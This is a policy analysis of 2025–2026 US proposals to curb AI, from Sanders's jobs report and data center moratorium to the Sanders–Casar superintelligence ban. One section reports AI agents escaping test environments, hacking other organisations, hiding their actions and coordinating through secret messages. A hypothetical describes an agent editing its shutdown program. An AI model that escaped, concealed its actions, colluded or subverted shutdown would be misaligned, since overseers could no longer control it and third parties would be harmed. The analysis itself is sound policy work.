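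On 6 October 2025, Sanders's staff on the Senate labor committee (HELP) published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. The report estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years, well over half of all the jobs in the country. The total included the jobs of 89% of fast food and counter workers, 64% of accountants and 47% of truck drivers.

Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) accurately described the report as a "ChatGPT-based analysis". The staff began with O*NET, a federal database that breaks occupations down into tasks. It had 15,638 detailed tasks for 774 occupations. The staff asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to put each task into one of four categories: impossible to automate within ten years, possible with a human involved, partly automatable or fully automatable. They told the model to consider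 robots and other machines as well as software.

The staff combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. They converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced and multiplied that by the number of people who held the job in 2023. The results added up to 97 million workers.

The weakest step is the conversion from tasks to jobs, for which the study gives no formula. If an occupation employs 100,000 people and its score converts to 50%, the method records 50,000 lost jobs. But an accounting firm that automates half of its accountants' work might keep all of them and take on more clients, especially if lower prices attract new ones. The method also leaves out any new jobs the technology creates, and assumes employers will find it worth paying for whatever the technology can do.

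The ratings are also doubtful. GPT-4.1 can describe what a nurse does, but there is no special reason to trust its predictions of what robots will be able to do in 2035. The study's account of its method mentions no comparison with human experts or past cases of automation. It took its approach from a paper by OpenAI researchers, who had estimated that language models and related software could affect more than half of the tasks in 46% of jobs, though an affected task may still need a person to do it.

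The staff admitted most of this. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called the result "one potential future". Sanders was less careful, saying he feared the figure "may be an underestimate", according to Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025). The study is best read as a language model's rough ranking of occupations by exposure. It gives no good reason to expect 97 million lost jobs, or to prefer that number to 20 million.

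The study does mention superintelligence in one table, which quotes Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". The staff listed the quotation as an example of companies adopting "artificial labor", next to Walmart's automated warehouses. Elsewhere they wrote that software engineers were creating their own replacements, "who in turn could create their own replacements". This nearly describes recursive self-improvement, but the study treats it as a threat to programmers.

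Besides the 32-hour week, its remedies include a tax on robots, a requirement that large corporations give workers at least 20% of their stock, and the right of workers to elect at least 45% of corporate board members. These measures would change who owned AI and who had a say in how employers used it, but none would stop a company from building a more capable model.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

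On 22 October the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it. So did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Prince Harry. The scientists included Bengio and several Nobel laureates, among them Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible. Few of these people would agree on tax policy, but they could all sign the statement because it left out how a government would enforce the ban and what else it should do about AI.

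Its preamble mentions economic obsolescence and lost freedoms as well as human extinction, but the conditions for lifting the ban mention neither jobs nor children, so a government could not end it by paying laid-off workers. Of the restrictions that populists had endorsed in this period, this one was the most clearly tied to superintelligence, because its first condition concerns the danger itself.

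The public-support condition lets people object for reasons other than safety. A truck driver who expected to lose his job could refuse his support even if every computer scientist declared the system safe. The condition makes the ban stronger than necessary for someone who cares only about control, but it also gives people who care mostly about jobs a reason to defend the ban.

Both conditions are vague. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, what share of the public would be enough, or who would decide. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, a much higher threshold than the one in Hawley's bill. A company could therefore build a system that matched people at most tasks without violating the prohibition that Bannon and the Nobel laureates supported.

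With the statement, the institute released a poll of American adults in which 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said that nobody should until it is shown to be safe. The total of 64% suggests that a conditional ban could have drawn wide support. But an organization campaigning for the ban commissioned the poll, and the figures do not show how many people would keep their answer if a ban meant slower medical research or a Chinese lead. The two groups also want different laws, because the 30% would keep the ban even if superhuman AI were shown to be safe.

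### Trump's December order and Bannon's objection

Trump and Republican leaders in Congress, by contrast, were trying to limit state AI regulation. The Sanders study had already criticized Trump's AI Action Plan for proposing to withhold AI-related money from states with "burdensome" rules. After Republican leaders failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, Trump signed an executive order against those laws on 11 December 2025.

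An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one put pressure on states in other ways. It required the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered onerous, and states with laws on the list could lose part of their BEAD broadband money. Cruz had tried to use the same funding to put pressure on states in June. White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would override state rules.

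The order directed those advisers to leave state child-safety laws out of the proposed override. By December, child safety had enough support that even the White House promised to spare these laws. The order did not exempt state laws on frontier models, such as the one California enacted in September, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. The Blackburn and Cruz compromise had made much the same distinction.

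Bannon opposed the order, as he had opposed the ban that the Senate rejected in July. He called the order unenforceable and blamed the technology executives around Trump, who he thought were enriching themselves and driving away the president's supporters. The Sanders study had criticized a similar group, singling out David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, for his ties to Musk and the investor Peter Thiel.

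Bannon also called AI the central issue of the age, but his immediate demand, withdrawing the order, would only have left states free to regulate. The prohibition he had endorsed in October still needed a bill in Congress.

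## January to August 2026: data centers, public ownership and the moral case for workers and families

On 16 December 2025, five days after Trump's order, Sanders called for a national moratorium on data center construction, citing jobs and children's development. Davidson reported in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (2025) that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so. When Denver announced a local moratorium in February 2026, Sanders recalled in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people had seen his idea as "radical, fringe and Luddite".

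Two days later, Sanders gave superintelligence as one of his reasons for banning new AI data centers. In a Senate speech that the Congressional Record printed as *Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026), he repeated his staff's estimate of nearly 100 million lost jobs, then discussed teenagers with AI companions, the loss of human control and the electricity that data centers use. He said he would introduce a bill to impose the ban "for all of these reasons."

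Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the bill on 25 March. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", though the bill would pause only data center construction.

### The findings and the ban

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with ten warnings, nearly all from people who run or have founded large companies. Six are predictions that machines will replace workers. The bill also states the personal fortunes of five of the speakers. Only one warning, Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", is plainly about extinction. A further list of calls for regulation and pauses includes the Statement on Superintelligence, but the bill's operative clauses never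 mention superintelligence.

The ban covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts with the heavy power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. The bill counts connected sites under common control as one, so a company could not avoid the ban by dividing a large center into small neighboring buildings.

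From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building such a center, or upgrade an existing one. The bill sets no fine for violations, but the Energy Secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each center's water use, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals and wages, but would not have to report which models a company trains there or how much computing it uses.

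### What would end the halt

The halt would last until Congress had passed one or more laws meeting eight conditions, and one of those laws had expressly ended it.

| Kind of condition | What the new laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| Safety | The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
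| Jobs and wealth | Policies prevent AI from displacing workers |
| | Americans share the wealth that AI companies generate |
| | New data centers create union jobs with strong labor standards |
| Environment, costs and local consent | New data centers do not raise consumers' utility bills |
| | They do not harm the environment or worsen climate change |
| | They receive no government subsidy |
| | Affected communities can approve or reject them |

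The safety condition would set a real limit on frontier AI, because a federal agency could refuse to approve a dangerous model. Hawley's 2025 testing bill did not give the Energy Department that power. But like that bill, the condition does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

If Congress created such an agency in 2027, with excellent scientists and the power to reject any model, construction would still be illegal until the other seven conditions were met, and none of those concern whether people can control AI. Congress would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers, which no government has managed with any earlier technology, and find a way to power data centers without raising anyone's electricity bill. If Congress met all seven of those conditions but created no approval agency, the halt would continue, so companies could not end it just by providing jobs and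 cheap electricity.

The conditions do not explicitly mention children, one of the two groups whose interests Sanders cited in December, or the shorter workweek he had listed among his safeguards in an op-ed.

The conditions would have less legal force than they appear to. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium in a single sentence without meeting any of them. The list is better understood as Sanders's opening position in a negotiation. He could give up seven conditions to get a strong approval agency, or give up the agency to get union jobs and a share of the wealth, and the bill does not indicate which he would choose. No negotiation has yet shown his priorities, because the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

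### The export rule

If the United States halted alone, opponents would argue that China would build instead. To address this, the bill would forbid exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Sanders's office said this would stop a race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build "an AI that destroys the planet".

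The rule is much broader than the embargo on China that Bannon wants. To get chips, a country would need laws comparable to those that end the American moratorium, covering union labor and electricity bills as well as safety. Probably no country has them all, so the ban would cover Britain and Japan as well as China from the day it was enacted. American control of hardware would put pressure on other governments to adopt the same terms, but a government that accepted strict limits on superintelligence without adopting American-style labor rules would still get no chips.

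The rule also covers only the movement of hardware. It would not remove chips already abroad or stop a foreign company from renting time on an American cluster over the internet.

### A developer with a cluster already running

Suppose a developer owns a cluster, a large group of linked chips, that performs 10²⁰ useful operations a second (a round number for illustration) when the Act takes effect. In his February speech, Sanders said that training the most advanced models would soon require 10²⁷ calculations. The cluster would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform that many.

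The developer could start training on the day the ban began, finish in under four months and release the model without breaking the law. Training a model at the 10²⁶ threshold in Hawley's testing bill would take 12 days. The 2023 open letter quoted in the findings instead asked for a pause in training itself, which would have prevented these runs.

The ban begins to matter at 10²⁸ operations. A run that size would take the same cluster more than three years, and the developer could not install more chips to shorten it. The cluster also has to serve customers. If they use half of it, the 116-day run takes 232 days, so a company with a popular product would have to choose between serving its users and training its next model quickly.

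A determined developer would have several ways around the shortage:

- It could improve its training methods. If researchers learned to get the same ability from a tenth of the computing, a 116-day run would produce a model that had previously needed three years.
- It could rent or buy capacity that other companies had already built, because the Act restricts construction and upgrades but not sales. Compact's *We Must Bend AI to Serve the Good*, an interview with Hawley in February 2026, has his rough count of 4,000 data centers in the United States and another 3,000 on the way. Many of the 4,000 are unsuited to training AI, but the halt would leave all of them running.
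- It could set existing models to work on AI research, which is the route to recursive self-improvement and needs no new building.

The bill would probably hurt the largest companies least, even though it is meant to weaken "Big Tech oligarchs". They would keep their existing clusters, while new competitors could not build their own.

A building ban therefore restrains frontier AI only weakly in its first year and more strongly later. Researchers disagree about whether progress will continue to require much larger clusters or come mainly from better methods, and the ban's eventual strength depends on the answer. One clear advantage over rules on training is that inspectors can see a construction site. Sanders claimed only that the ban would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up", and a halt of several years might do that. But the ban identifies a data center by its power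 supply, cooling and use, so it is not by itself a frontier limit, although adopting such a limit is one of the conditions for ending it.

### The public's half of the industry

In June 2026 Sanders proposed that the public take control of large AI companies through ownership. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the public half of each company through a one-time tax payable in shares. A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned pool of investments. The best-known American example, Alaska's, pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money.

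The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of the total. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a company with 100 shares would have to give the Treasury 100 new ones, which would halve the existing owners' stake. Companies that also do business outside AI would have to split off the AI part within 90 days.

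A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares and choose directors. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker, and the Senate would confirm them. The members would pursue five goals, which the bill does not rank: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

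Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's market value on direct payments, health care, education and housing. Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American if all of it went to direct payments. Such spending would largely meet the wealth-sharing condition in his data center bill.

The idea of a public stake had unusual support. Trump said there was "something very interesting about it", and OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Neither had endorsed a tax of half the industry's shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

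### Would a public owner slow the industry down?

Sanders presented the fund partly as a way to restrain AI, saying in his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". The obvious objection is that a government that owns half of an industry profits when the industry grows, and so has a reason not to slow it.

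Payments would rise and fall with the fund's market value. If that value doubled to $14 trillion, the yearly payment could double to about $2,000. If the commission forced a pause that halved the value, the payment could drop to about $500, and households would know that the commission had caused the drop. According to the bill's findings, Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. Sanders told AP that the public would not lose money even if the AI bubble burst. That is true in the sense that the public would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would still lose income.

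The fund would also need cash. The bill bars payments that would require selling shares, but AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Companies without profits have little to pay in dividends. The commission might press them to earn money faster, or Congress might have to borrow to keep up the payments.

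Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that a government with a stake in AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally, since it also buys from, taxes and investigates them, and can prosecute them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Norway's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits the problem by holding no more than 10% of any public company.

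The reply is that the present owners already profit from growth and bear little of the expense or harm it causes. A government would also gain from a rising share price, but it would have to pay unemployment benefits to the people AI replaced, and its voters would suffer the effects of any disaster. The bill tries to give weight to those other interests by letting the public's directors put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit, and by barring shareholders from suing them for it. American Action Forum, a free-market group, opposes the bill partly because it expects such directors to slow innovation. If the group is right, profit would not determine the commission's decisions, and people who want AI development to slow down have less reason to fear the fund.

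The reply shows that the commission could restrain the companies, but three features of the bill make it an unreliable check. First, 50% of the votes is enough to block a proposal but not to pass one if all the other owners oppose it. The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, so founders could not outvote it with special stock. Still, a company's managers may start a training run without asking shareholders, and a deadlocked board could leave them free to continue.

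The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies to coordinate their competitive conduct. The clause is meant to prevent a government cartel, but a pause across the whole industry would be such coordination. The commission could perhaps stop one developer while its rivals carried on, but that would cost the public money and do little for safety. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the clause when all the public's directors have the same goals. The commission might therefore manage a pause anyway, though a court could stop it.

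Finally, the bill's effect would depend on who sits on the commission. With the officeholders of June 2026, Trump would have nominated all seven members, and Mike Johnson would have drawn up three of the seven lists. Trump later called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and Johnson rejects a moratorium. A summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, promises a member with expertise in AI safety, but the bill itself requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI, so a former product manager could qualify.

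The fund is mainly a plan for distributing wealth. It would give the public a say over frontier AI without requiring anyone to refuse anything, and refusing would cost voters more money. An amendment could weaken that incentive by fixing the payments in advance instead of letting them rise with share prices. Congress would then have to find the money elsewhere in a bad year, and Sanders could no longer promise that the public would share in the boom.

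### Hawley's June essays

Hawley made his own case in religious and moral terms the same month. He previewed it in a speech on 4 June, telling Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026). Two essays followed on 9 and 10 June.

*The American Covenant's Answer to AI* (Hawley, 2026), published by the religious magazine First Things, draws an idea of liberty from the Puritans' promise aboard the ship *Arbella* in 1630 to live under God's laws. This liberty protects workers, widows and orphans, and Hawley contrasts it with a false freedom in which the strong oppress the weak. He denies that unregulated markets made America rich. He argues that Americans have repeatedly chosen to shape their economy by moral principles and should do the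 same with AI.

The alternative Hawley describes is a "K-shaped" country, where a few people rise along the upper arm and come to own and run most things while everyone else slides down the lower one. According to the Engineering Ethics Blog's (2026) summary of the argument, he sees the progressive elite in government and the economic elite of Silicon Valley as largely the same class. He traces their outlook to the Progressive Era of a century ago, when reformers wanted experts to govern. This target suits a right-wing populist better than Sanders's billionaires do, because Hawley can attack regulators and companies together.

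The other essay, for The Free Press, starts in Festus, Missouri, a city of about 14,000 people. Residents packed a school gymnasium to question a $6 billion data center. The council approved it, and a few weeks later voters removed every incumbent up for reelection. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley (2026) concludes from this that AI is "a question of self-government" and that ordinary people should decide what it is for.

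He then makes demands under three headings. On jobs, he wants the government to track the labor market and help workers adapt. He rejects a universal basic income because he thinks work gives people dignity and a place in society: "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem." Sanders's payments of $1,000 a year are too small to replace a wage, but Hawley's objection would apply to the larger payments Sanders hopes will follow.

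Hawley wants binding laws that make data center companies supply their own power, protect household electricity rates and safeguard local water. He had introduced the GRID Act in February to achieve the electricity goals. In an interview published in The Lion as *Sen. Hawley*, he added that companies should get local residents' approval before they build.

The third heading is safety, by which he means children's safety. He writes that the "most dangerous frontier" of AI is "your child's bedroom", and his remedy is the GUARD Act. He had taken the same position in the February interview with Compact. Asked there about the greatest risks, he deferred to people who knew more about the technical and national security dangers, put the replacement of workers first, and proposed to start with chatbot companions for minors.

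In his Free Press essay, Hawley fears other people rather than runaway machines, despite what the title suggests. He ends with C.S. Lewis's argument that the conquest of nature becomes the conquest of some men by others, and he calls this, rather than job loss, the final stake. "We are not raw material in the hands of Silicon Valley," he writes. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would not resolve that fear and might make things worse, since its owners could then do whatever they liked.

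A frontier developer could meet every demand in the Free Press essay by building its own power plant, protecting the water supply and keeping its chatbots from harming children, and still train the most powerful model in the world without showing it to anyone. The essay never mentions superintelligence or his 2025 testing bill. He had not abandoned the bill, which his office lists alongside five others in a note above the text. But he did not use the essay to campaign for it, though he had two national magazines in which to explain what Congress should do about AI.

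His principle of self-government could support a limit on frontier AI. If the residents of Festus may refuse a data center, the country may presumably refuse a superintelligence. It is less clear how he would enforce such a limit without the experts he distrusts, because only specialists can test whether a model deceives its operators. His testing bill suggests a slow approach that is consistent with the essays, in which officials measure and Congress decides.

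### McCormick's case against the "doomers"

Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, started from much the same complaints in a speech to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. City Journal published the speech. He grew up in Bloomsburg, where the carpet mill employed 2,000 people until globalization came, and he says people there fear AI because they remember losing those jobs. He worries that chatbots will exploit children and that the rich will take all the gains. He points out that the top 1% own nearly a third of the country's wealth, while the bottom half owns 2.5%.

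McCormick nevertheless rejects the "doomers", who he says sometimes seem to root against America. The word often refers to people who expect AI to kill everyone, but he uses it for those who predict mass unemployment. He is equally skeptical of "utopians" who resist any guardrails. He cites early evidence that the companies investing most in AI are hiring, though this is weak evidence of how more capable systems will affect employment.

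McCormick says Sanders's plan to take half the industry's equity would cripple American prosperity, and he would rather help more people buy shares. He also opposes a moratorium, partly because China would gain from one. He admits the industry has earned its bad reputation by buying land through shell companies and hiding its plans for power and water. By his count, communities had passed more than 300 local bans, and New York had just adopted the first statewide moratorium on very large data centers. He proposes that developers and communities make their own "covenant", in which developers pay for their power, conserve water, hire locally and disclose their plans early.

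Sanders, Hawley and McCormick all want to stop data centers from raising household electricity bills. All three would also give local people more influence over construction, though only Sanders and Hawley clearly want residents to be able to refuse it. These shared positions are the easiest part of their programs to combine, but they would do little to restrict frontier AI. They might even help the industry, because a developer with its own gas plant doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, and a town that expects lower bills has less reason to object.

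McCormick wants any review of models to be "swift and light", except for those that pose credible biological, cyber or nuclear risks, which he says "demand extraordinary scrutiny". He suggests a body like FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. His exception does not cover loss of control, and he does not say whether scrutiny could end in a refusal. But unlike Sanders's building ban and the demands in Hawley's Free Press essay, it would treat models differently according to what they can do.

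## September 2026: the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders's next bill would restrict AI models according to what they can do, whereas the March bill covered data centers. He and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

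On 3 September, the sponsors published only an announcement and a one-page summary of the bill, although MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives that as the date of introduction. The announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the legislation "forthcoming". On 14 September, Casar was still promising the text "in the coming days", in an NPR interview transcribed in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). By the time the sponsors introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, they had changed the definition of superintelligence.

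### The summer's escaped agents

The sponsors were responding to a series of incidents in which AI systems broke into other organizations' computers. The most serious was the July attack on Hugging Face. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The agents tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that their human supervisors had prohibited them.

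Sanders's office reported that the agents had exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, including one that read "We should obey collective", and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI later acknowledged the system had also reached four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments run by outside companies and entered the systems of real organizations. A Meta model hacked another company after a test setup error gave it internet access.

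The OpenAI incident is better evidence than Meta's that developers are losing control. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated and then coordinated with one another, while Meta's incident was partly an ordinary configuration error that more careful engineers could have avoided. But few people would call any of these models superintelligent, so the incidents support a pause, or a ban on particular dangerous abilities, more directly than a ban on superintelligence.

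Sanders and Casar also presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to their own promises. Meta had said that it would "stop development" if its technology outgrew the company's ability to operate it safely, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar commitments. Because these promises are voluntary, a company can withdraw its own when a competitor gets ahead, whereas a statute would bind all of them at once.

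### From a development plan to approval

The bill sets no condition for lifting its ban on superintelligence. The ban would stay in force until Congress amended the law, even if scientists unanimously agreed that superintelligence was safe. In this respect the bill is stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which would allow development to resume once scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it.

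The pause would last until the Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. In the House version, it would apply to systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second, like the one imagined earlier to test the data center bill, would reach that threshold in about 28 hours. The data center bill would have let the same cluster run for four months or more.

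After the pause, a developer would deal with the department at several stages. The sponsors' materials and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe the following process:

1. The developer submits a plan to the department before development begins.
2. The department monitors the system throughout its life for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks.
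3. If it finds any, it supervises their removal.
4. The developer obtains final approval before releasing the system to the public.

If a system turned out to be superintelligent, the department would supervise its destruction. A board of scientific and technical experts would advise it.

The fourth step is a clear frontier limit, because the department could refuse, a power that Hawley's 2025 testing bill did not give officials.

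Removing a capability from a model is difficult. Developers can train a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, but the knowledge may remain in its weights, and someone who has the weights can often train it to stop refusing. Destroying a model is also difficult because it is a set of files. The department would have to find every copy, and a single employee could prevent that by keeping one on a hard drive.

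Individuals who violated or circumvented the pause or the bans could spend up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Dissolving a company would not by itself eliminate its model or its engineers' knowledge, which is one reason the department would also need the power to destroy systems.

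The bill would also make it American policy to seek agreements with other countries against superintelligence, and to use measures such as export controls to keep anyone from building it. The sponsors' description connects these controls only to superintelligence, unlike the export rule in the data center bill, so a foreign government could cooperate without copying American labor policy.

### The two definitions of superintelligence

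Each definition has two tests, and a system needs to meet only one. The first compares the system with people, and the second concerns what it could do to them. The 3 September summary and the 23 September release (reposted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*) differ as follows.

| | Summary, 3 September | Release, 23 September |
|---|---|---|
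| Performance compared with humans | Matches or exceeds it | Exceeds it |
| Where | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Power to do harm | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Can destroy or disempower humanity |
| Example of that harm | Overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government | Overthrowing the federal government |

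A system that performs as well as people in seven domains out of ten and better than them in the other three would be a superintelligence under the earlier wording, because it matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains. The later wording would exclude it, because it exceeds them in only three. The change raises the threshold from roughly human-level AI to AI that is clearly above human level, which is closer to what researchers usually mean by "superintelligence".

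The sponsors may have been correcting a drafting mistake rather than making a concession. Their 3 September announcement already referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", although the accompanying summary covered systems that only match it.

Dropping the word "undermining" also helps, because overthrowing the federal government is a much stricter test. A government can accuse almost any critic of undermining it, and an official might have applied the term to a chatbot that helped people organize protests.

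Neither version specifies which humans to use for comparison. A model can do better than an average adult at organic chemistry and still do worse than a chemist. In Washington on 15 September, Sanders called superintelligence a mind "smarter than any human" (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026). By that definition, a model would have to outperform the best human in each field. If a court chose the average adult instead, the ban could apply years earlier.

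The first branch of the Sanders and Casar definition doesn't require the system to be uncontrollable, although the sponsors usually describe superintelligence that way. Hawley's testing bill did require a potential to circumvent human control. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a system that exceeded people in most domains would be illegal even if it obeyed its owner perfectly. The ban therefore also addresses Hawley's fear of what the owners of an obedient system might do. Casar mentioned both dangers when he introduced the bill, warning of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". Concern about the power of technology companies and fear of losing control each support the ban independently.

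That same week, Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. This made the vocabulary harder to follow, since his term would cover any AI, including a spam filter.

### The ban on precursor characteristics

The bill's most far-reaching clause concerns systems that are not superintelligent. Del Schlangen, who examined the introduced text for Reason in November, found that it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them. Reason and Roll Call between them describe five:

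- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means helping someone to design a weapon they could not otherwise have designed
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

The ban on deployment covers use inside the company as well as release to the public, which closes a gap in Hawley's testing bill and in the safety condition of the data center bill. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. The bill uses the term only once and does not define it, but its first precursor characteristic outlaws the kind of system a developer would need for recursive self-improvement.

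### Three systems under the final text

The bill's definition of superintelligence probably does not cover the frontier models of late 2026. The best models outdo most people at many written tasks, but it would be hard to show that they exceed human performance in most domains if the standard is a competent professional, and no one has shown that they could destroy or disempower humanity.

The precursor clause, however, could apply to models that already exist. In their release of 23 September, the sponsors wrote that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the leading models have at least two of the characteristics the clause bans, and their developers would be breaking the law by possessing them.

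The bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" leaves some room for argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the pace without AI would be below 1.5. By that estimate, AI has made progress more than a third faster and at most twice as fast. Lawyers could disagree about whether that counts as "greatly." But as Schlangen points out, the bill also bans systems that "automate" research, with no such qualifier.

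So the bill might work as a recall of existing products as well as a pause on new ones. Casar seems not to intend a recall. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The department would have to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies would have some chance to bring a model into compliance. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on possessing the model at all.

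In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives an agent a programming task and then orders it to shut down. The agent complies in 97 runs out of 100, but in the other three it edits the program that would have switched it off. The announcement of 3 September would clearly have banned this agent, because the proposed ban included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The later release instead lists that ability among those the department would remove. The agent might also fall under the precursor clause, especially if it deceived its operators by concealing the edit.

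A 3% rate would probably not exempt the developer, because the bill covers capacities and one run is enough to demonstrate a capacity. This gives companies a reason not to test, since a company that runs a thousand careful tests is likely to find a banned trait eventually, while one that runs none has no evidence against it. Monitoring by the department would reduce the problem if officials ran their own tests instead of relying on what companies chose to report.

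A small open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run a copy, might have 8 billion parameters and be trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model would need about 5 × 10²³ operations (6 × 8 billion × 10 trillion). That is about a twentieth of the threshold for the pause in the House version. The model is also nowhere near superintelligence, so its developer might expect the bill not to affect it.

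The list of characteristics, however, describes a system's abilities rather than its size. Even a small chatbot can deceive someone if a user tells it to play a con man, so the clause, read literally, could criminalize every student who has downloaded one. A court would probably avoid that result by reading the list in light of the phrase "could lead to" and asking whether such deception brings anyone closer to superintelligence. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a minimum level of ability for each characteristic. A threshold based on computing alone would be worse, because developers keep making small models more capable.

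### No conditions on jobs, children or ownership

The sponsors' three descriptions of the bill list no provisions on wages, layoffs, AI companions or who owns the companies. The sponsors would end the pause once there is a working regulator, clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders repeated those conditions in his speech of 15 September. The pause could therefore end without a shorter workweek, a public dividend or a law protecting children from chatbots. The data center bill, by contrast, had made its halt depend partly on jobs.

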